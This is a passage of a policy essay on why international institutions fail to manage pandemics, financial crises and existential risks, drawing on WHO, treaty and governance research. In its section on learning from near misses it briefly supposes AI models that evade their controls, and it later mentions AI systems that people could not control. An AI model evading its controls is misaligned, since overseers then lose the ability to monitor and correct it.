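People who know the subject also leave when talks run long. The Australian diplomat Madeleine Heywood stepped down as a vice-chair in July 2026, saying that her baby was six months old when the talks began and was now five and a half. The co-chair and another vice-chair left too. In November Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped lead the negotiations on the main agreement, joined the leadership, as Cullinan reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

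At the November session, member states renewed their commitment to finish the PABS Annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In July the Director-General had said many members thought they could finish in 2026.

### Which explanation fits each failure?

Several failures had more than one cause, so the table also gives the main reason to doubt each match.

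| Failure | Explanation that fits best | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Late information and access in January 2020 | Mismatched cooperation: the WHO relied on a government with reasons to hold back | Doctors were still learning about a new disease |
| Cautious advice about spread between people | Bureaucracy: staff applied their usual standard of evidence | The regulations encouraged caution |
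| Emergency declared about eight days late | Slow adaptation: the procedure was too slow for this kind of virus | The experts disagreed |
| Little action in February | None of the five: national governments misjudged the threat | A new virus in a complex system is hard to judge |
| Disrupted food and supply chains | Complexity | Export controls were deliberate |
| Unequal vaccine supply and the WHO's funding gap | Mismatched cooperation: governments put their own people first | Factories were scarce, and governments faced a recession |
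| American notice of withdrawal in July 2020 | Polarisation | The WHO had made real mistakes |
| Earlier advice ignored | Slow adaptation, mainly because governments were indifferent | Nobody knows how much the advice would have helped |
| Annex unfinished in November 2026 | Mismatched cooperation: interests conflict over who pays and who goes first | Distrust between the two sides also matters |

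Mismatched cooperation explains more of these failures than anything else. But none of the five explanations accounts well for the lost month, which may have been the most damaging failure. Faster rules or a bolder WHO would have helped only if governments had listened.

### What COVID-19 can teach about worse disasters

The WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. Rhodes and Kemp's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 50 times as high. As Kreienkamp and Pegram wrote in 2020, recovery from COVID-19 was "not in question", but recovery from a much deadlier pandemic would be uncertain.

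The COVID-19 pandemic provides fairly good evidence about incentives. A government that fears losing trade may hide an outbreak whether it is mild or deadly, and governments would probably want to keep scarce medicines at home in either case. The pandemic also shows how long parts of the response take even when scientists and companies hurry. Vaccines were developed in record time, but people still went almost a year without one.

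COVID-19 gives much weaker evidence about how governments would behave if the danger were greater. Waiting might look less attractive if a disease killed a third of the people it infected. In Milinski's experiment, students cooperated more when they were more likely to lose their money. But greater fear could also lead to more hoarding. During COVID-19, most nurses, lorry drivers and power-station workers kept going to work. If they had stayed at home, shortages of food and electricity might have killed many people whom the virus didn't.

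In 2020, governments could also learn from their mistakes. They watched what happened in Wuhan and northern Italy, and some that acted late still brought their outbreaks under control. They might not have that chance with a pathogen that spread widely before anyone fell ill.

An engineered pathogen would put even more strain on a system that relies on governments to report outbreaks. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. If a contagious pathogen escaped from such a laboratory today, the WHO would have to consult the government responsible before declaring an emergency.

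## Whether a different design would do better

Governments could amend the International Health Regulations to remove that duty to consult. People who blame faulty design would expect the new rule to save lives, while those who blame power would expect a government with something to hide to ignore the rule and its allies to protect that government.

### The case that institutions only reflect power

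Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, gives one of the best-known statements of the power explanation. He is a realist, one of a school of scholars who explain world politics mainly by competition between states, and he starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some military ability to hurt others.
3. No state can be certain what others intend.
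4. States want above all to survive.
5. They plan how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

In "The False Promise of International Institutions", John Mearsheimer argues that states often cooperate but never stop competing for security. In his view, great powers set up institutions to suit themselves, and the institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior".

Mearsheimer was writing about war and peace after the Cold War. Applying his argument to reform of the WHO or the climate treaties requires a further inference that, if rules only reflect what powerful states want, new rules will change little until those states want something else.

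Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would keep investing in institutions that don't matter. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and find the rival theory more congenial. Ruggie pointed out that American governments after the Second World War had institutional aims as well as an interest in power, and that they pursued those aims through the UN, NATO and European unification. The realist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in The National Interest's *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, took Keohane and Martin to be agreeing with Mearsheimer, because they themselves thought institutions made a difference "in conjunction with power realities".

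But if a result depends on both power and rules, changing the rules can change the result. Powerful states wrote the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and the ban then changed other states' interests by making it costly to stay outside the treaty.

The fourth assumption also weakens the argument when the danger is existential, because states that want above all to survive should want to prevent human extinction. A realist can answer that each state would still worry about a rival secretly keeping its weapons. That worry is a good reason to expect disarmament agreements to be difficult, but also a reason to design better inspections.

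### Where the two explanations disagree

Most failures fit both explanations, because governments with conflicting interests also tend to write weak rules. Their predictions differ in four situations.

| Situation | Prediction if design matters most | Prediction if power matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The rules change but interests don't | Results change | Results stay much the same |
| Interests change but the rules don't | Results stay much the same | Results change |
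| Strong members want success but the rules are unsuitable | The institution fails | Members find a way round the rules |
| The rules are suitable but strong members don't want to use them | The institution at least partly succeeds | The institution fails |

Some earlier cases support one explanation over the other. Governments made more progress on HFCs after moving them into a better-designed treaty, which supports the design explanation. Vetoes in the Security Council tripled while the voting rule stayed the same, which supports the power explanation. The 2008 financial crisis tests the third row, because every large economy wanted to avoid another depression.

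### The financial crisis of 2008

Hale and Held see the crisis and the populist backlash that followed as a failure of governance. They blame inadequate regulation in the major economies and at the global level. In *The System Worked*, Drezner (2014) looks at what governments did after the crash began and compares the results with the Great Depression.

| Measure | After the 1929 crash | After the 2008 crash |
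|---|---|---|
| Change in world output over three years | About −3%, −4% and −4% (1930–32) | −0.6%, +5.2% and +4.0% (2009–11) |
| Industrial output after four years | About a third lower | 10% higher |
| World trade after four years | 25% lower | More than 5% higher |

The recovery is more impressive because the initial shock was worse. In the first year, trade fell more than twice as far as it had after 1929. Drezner himself expected the worst at the time, according to Boston Review. Its reviewer agrees that the world avoided another Great Depression.

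Drezner judges the response by a list from the economist Charles Kindleberger, who studied the 1930s. In a crisis, somebody must keep markets open to countries that need to sell, lend when private lenders won't, and supply banks with cash. Governments and central banks did all of these:

- New trade barriers in the first year affected less than 0.8% of world trade.
- The IMF arranged more than $140 billion in loans for 17 countries within ten months, and governments agreed to triple its resources to $750 billion.
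- The central banks of the largest rich economies agreed to swap currencies without limit. The European Central Bank, for example, could obtain dollars and lend them to European banks that owed dollars.

Regulators also agreed on new banking rules, Basel III, which tripled the core capital banks must hold against losses. Reaching agreement took two years, compared with more than six for the previous version.

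Hale and Held mostly judge whether institutions prevented the crisis, while Drezner mostly judges how they responded to it. He agrees that the earlier banking rules failed to prevent it, and thinks they may have made it worse. Prevention matters far more for an existential risk, since there may be nobody left to organise a response. A system that regulates badly would therefore be a poor model for controlling engineered viruses, even if it responds well to crises.

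They also disagree about the consequences, partly because they wrote at different times. In 2014 Drezner could quote a sociologist who saw no surge of protectionist nationalism. Hale and Held, writing after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, argue that the scale of the political damage became clear only several years after the crash.

Drezner takes seriously the possibility that the response came from the great powers wanting the same thing rather than from good design. His main evidence against this is that governments also gave rising powers more influence, which countries that stood to lose influence had reason to resist. The G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, replaced the smaller G8 as the main forum for economic cooperation. But the older powers gave up less than this suggests, since the United States kept its veto at the IMF.

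He also cites Germany, whose finance minister attacked "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008. Yet in 2009 Germany spent more on stimulus than all but two other countries. Drezner credits pressure from economists and other G20 members for the change. But Germany's economy also shrank by more than 5% that year, which would have tempted most governments to spend.

The swap lines support the power explanation. The United States supplied the dollars and, among emerging economies, chose Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea to receive them. No global institution could have forced it to include any other country. Drezner's own tentative explanation is that people had underestimated American power and the durability of free-market ideas.

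Trade supports the design explanation somewhat better. Congress wanted the American stimulus of 2009 to favour American suppliers, but a WTO agreement on government purchasing weakened the strictest provisions. The United States was the strongest member and faced strong pressure at home to break the rules, so the agreement seems to have had some effect of its own. On the whole, though, the response to the 2008 crisis fits the prediction that strong states will work around unsuitable institutions when they badly want a result. It also helped that governments didn't have to create the IMF and the WTO during the crisis.

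### What 224 studies found about treaties

One crisis can't settle the dispute, so it helps to look at many agreements at once. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review they wrote with colleagues, the first to combine the statistical research on what treaties achieve. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, led the work.

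The team searched 11 databases, found 24,096 records, and kept 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine. The team had announced its main comparisons in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to look for striking results afterwards.

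Treaties on trade and finance had the effects governments intended. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, while the GATT, a trade agreement, was associated with less child labour.

They then looked at features that negotiators can choose. Outside trade and finance, treaties seemed to work better if they provided for penalties, such as fines or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier adds that trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, and that groups of fewer than about five countries seemed to get better results.

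Unexpectedly, studies found the largest effects when governments signed a treaty, much smaller ones when they ratified it, and none when it came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman takes this as a sign that negotiations change governments' behaviour by building shared expectations. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

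The same problem affects the finding on enforcement. Suppose governments already plan to do what 50 treaties require, but not what another 50 require. They include penalties in 40 of the first group, because the penalties will never hurt them, but in only 10 of the second. If governments always carry out their plans and penalties have no effect, 80% of the treaties with penalties will still succeed, compared with 20% of those without. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing similar countries, but they can't observe governments' private plans.

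There are other reasons for caution:

- Failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none. Some treaties have had little rigorous study.
- Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which leaves few outsiders to compare with its members.
- To combine different outcomes, the team converted results into z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its margin of uncertainty. A 1% improvement with an uncertainty of 0.25 points scores 4, while a 50% improvement with an uncertainty of 25 points scores only 2. The scores are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

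The method is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for fifty years rises from 61% to 78%, which is a large benefit. But fifty years without nuclear war is the more likely outcome with or without the treaty, so observing it would give researchers very little evidence about whether the treaty worked.

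Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. That is too strong for existential risks, where even a small reduction could justify a lot of effort. Still, their review gives reason to doubt that reporting and transparency will be enough. It is also some evidence against strict realism, because it suggests that including enforcement in a treaty's design may make a difference.

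### Designs that expect to be wrong

Kreienkamp and Pegram propose adaptive design, a more thorough change than adding penalties. Governments would keep revising both the institution they first set up and their understanding of the problem. The members of the Montreal Protocol did this when they replaced a plan to halve CFC use with a full phase-out.

Kreienkamp and Pegram want their principles to supplement the old methods, which still suit complicated work such as vaccine production. They group the principles into three overlapping stages.

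| Stage | Main principles |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Study the whole system, share data openly, and consult the people affected |
| Trying responses | Set broad limits, let many groups experiment within them, and make sure failures stay small |
| Adjusting | Look for small changes with large effects, watch for side effects, keep evaluating, and guard against abuse |

Kreienkamp and Pegram stress that officials should watch slow changes as well as fast ones. A health service losing nurses over ten years is much easier to miss than infections rising during an epidemic.

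The stage of trying responses draws on polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres overlap and learn from one another, with no central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often solve shared problems this way. Kreienkamp and Pegram give the example of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which the WHO connects laboratories, public health bodies, charities and international organisations. The WHO used a similar arrangement in March 2003, when it asked 11 laboratories in nine countries to look for the cause of SARS. The laboratories shared their results daily and identified a new coronavirus within about a month.

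Experimentalist governance adds a routine for learning. Participants agree on a broad goal, try different ways to reach it, report to one another, and revise both the goal and the methods based on what they find. A good example is tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, where boats set their nets around dolphins because tuna swim beneath them. In 1986 the boats killed about 130,000 dolphins. A 1992 agreement gave each large boat a yearly limit on dolphin deaths and required it to carry an observer. Captains could choose how to stay within the limit, and a panel of governments, fishing companies and conservationists reviewed the results. In 1993 the boats killed fewer than 4,000 dolphins.

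The agreement wasn't the only reason dolphin deaths fell. They had already fallen to about 15,000 in 1992, after the United States restricted imports of tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins and the largest canning companies stopped buying tuna caught this way. As with the ozone treaty, access to a large market gave everyone a reason to take part.

Informal clubs are groups of states that cooperate without a binding treaty. In 2008 and 2009, members of one such club, the G20, could agree on emergency measures without waiting for the whole UN. According to figures that Drezner cites, G20 members carried out 61.5% of their priority commitments from the 2009 London summit and 77% of those from the 2012 Los Cabos summit, though he acknowledges that the commitments had probably become easier to keep by then.

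Javier Solana, a former secretary-general of NATO, and Saz-Carranza think the multilateral system can no longer organise collective action, so they want governments to rely more on such informal arrangements. These include partnerships with private groups, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, which has helped immunise more than a billion children since 2000. Solana and Saz-Carranza accept that informal arrangements take more effort to negotiate and can't guarantee uniform rules.

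These examples show that alternatives to the classic treaty organisation can work when power or shared interests support them. No government wanted SARS to spread, tuna fleets wanted to sell to Americans, and the G20's members all feared a depression. Governments that compete over AI or biological weapons may not have such a clear reason to share what they know.

### When an error could be fatal

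Adaptive design has a more serious problem with existential risks, because nobody could learn from a fatal error. Kreienkamp and Pegram recognise this, and insist that experiments must do little harm if they fail and that the harm must not be able to spread. They mention experiments that make viruses more infectious, which could help scientists understand pandemics but could also cause one.

But their own theory makes this condition hard to meet. They argue that complex systems regularly surprise people who understand the parts, so a government would struggle to know beforehand that a failure will stay small.

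Experience alone can't safely show whether a different design would do better. To be 95% confident that a policy has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe per trial, a government would need about 300 trials without a catastrophe. If the true chance were 1%, 300 trials would have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

One reply is that governments can learn from near misses. If one dangerous incident in a hundred becomes a disaster, an average of 99 near misses will come before the first disaster. Airlines and regulators already use this approach. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous incidents in confidence to a system run by NASA, with some protection from punishment. A similar system could cover laboratory leaks or AI models that evade their controls. However, companies and armed forces have more to lose from such reports than pilots do, and some disasters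 might come without near misses.

Simulations avoid the danger of a real crisis, but they test only what their designers think of. In October 2019, ten weeks before the first reports from Wuhan, Johns Hopkins University and its partners simulated the global spread of a new coronavirus. The organisers had imagined the threat well, but one exercise for a small group of participants could hardly change how governments would respond.

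Governments take a risk more seriously after a smaller failure, as some in Asia did after SARS and MERS. But the lessons they draw can mislead them. A government that relied on isolating people with symptoms, as it had with SARS, would have missed many early cases of COVID-19.

Governments can also test an institution without risking the danger it controls. In 2009 British and Norwegian experts practised checking that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed country. The warhead was a mock-up, so a mistake by the inspectors could not have let anyone steal a bomb. Governments could test inspections of laboratories or data centres in the same way. This seems the best answer to the objection, although a friendly exercise can't show how a hostile government would behave.

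The remaining reply is to forbid the most dangerous actions and experiment only within those limits. Kolt and colleagues support early limits on AI because the cost of precautions tends to grow steadily, while the harm from a failure that spreads between systems can multiply. Suppose a precaution costs 1 a month, and the harm it would prevent starts at 1 and doubles every month. After six months, the precaution has cost 6 and the harm has reached 64. The precaution is then worth its cost even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the harm is real.

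They would therefore let a regulator tighten safety standards after early tests find a dangerous ability in an AI model, without waiting for the final results. Critics object that such precautions delay useful technologies. The objection has some force, since people can also die when a medicine is delayed, but it is weaker when the harm the precautions guard against would be permanent.

Somebody has to set the limits, which brings back the problem of power. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of "red lines" around systems that people couldn't control or contain. Negotiators would have to define those systems, persuade the leading countries to give them up, and check whether anyone was cheating. Adaptive design can help governments improve the rules within such limits, but it doesn't give them a way to agree on the limits.

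### Who answers to whom

Informal clubs can act quickly partly because they leave countries out. Roughly one person in three lives in a country without a seat at the G20. Stuenkel describes research by the political economist Robert Wade, who found that Western states led by Britain and the United States kept the General Assembly largely out of the debate about the financial crisis in 2009, and kept the subject in organisations they dominated. This complicates Drezner's success story, because some of the speed came from excluding countries that might have asked for different policies.

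A small group of countries may still be the right place to begin. If three countries could end a dangerous kind of AI research by themselves, it would be foolish for them to wait for 190 others. But the other countries would want to know that the three had stopped, and that they weren't using safety as an excuse to keep a profitable technology for themselves. The group could at least give them access to inspection reports and the right to question its members in public.

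Polycentric arrangements raise the opposite worry, that they include organisations with too much to gain. Chesterman points out that a handful of companies make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI. Governments need these companies' expertise, but a company that helps write a rule can also weaken it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

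When many bodies share responsibility, it is also hard to know whom to blame. If a network of laboratories, companies and agencies misses an outbreak, each can say that it expected another to report it. Kreienkamp and Pegram suggest open data, public assemblies and penalties that increase with each violation. They concede that nobody at the global level can seriously penalize a powerful state that breaks the rules. This matters a great deal because Hoffman's review found no measurable benefit from transparency and oversight alone.

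### A stronger central authority

If nobody can impose those costs, one answer is to create a body that can. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some politicians wanted to give the WHO powers like those of a weapons inspector. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in 2025, the researchers Rakhyun Kim and Peter Bridgewater proposed a global scientific body that could issue binding recommendations to environmental treaties. Briefly's *International environmental treaties cannot be reformed through rational design* quotes a reply calling the idea "wrong-headed". Governments that couldn't agree about plastics would at least have to agree in advance to follow the body's recommendations.

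The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kreienkamp and Pegram cite, has considered a much stronger authority, one that would need to watch almost everybody. He argues that if technology ever made it easy for individuals to destroy civilisation, perhaps only very effective policing and global governance could prevent it.

Whether centralising makes people safer depends on how many governments have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of adopting a disastrous policy on some technology, and a world authority would have the same 10% chance. If one government's mistake is enough to destroy everyone, the chance of disaster is about 65% with ten governments and 10% with one authority. If people can recover as long as a single government gets it right, the chance falls to one in ten billion with ten governments but stays at 10% with one authority. A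 central authority therefore makes more sense for a contagious engineered virus than for farming policy, where countries with good harvests can help the others.

The calculation leaves out the danger that the authority becomes oppressive. People under a national dictatorship can sometimes flee, get help from abroad or wait for a rival state to defeat it. Under a world dictatorship with modern surveillance, they might have none of these options. If such a dictatorship lasted indefinitely, it could itself be an existential catastrophe. An attempt to create a world government by force could also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

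Solana and Saz-Carranza dismiss world government as unfeasible, and realists would agree. A body with one narrow power, such as inspecting laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses, would threaten states less and might be easier for them to accept.

Governments have already created one such power. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member country, and the accused government has no right to refuse. In the treaty's first 25 years no member demanded one, even after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but governments also had reasons not to demand one, since inspectors might find nothing and the accused country could demand an inspection in return.
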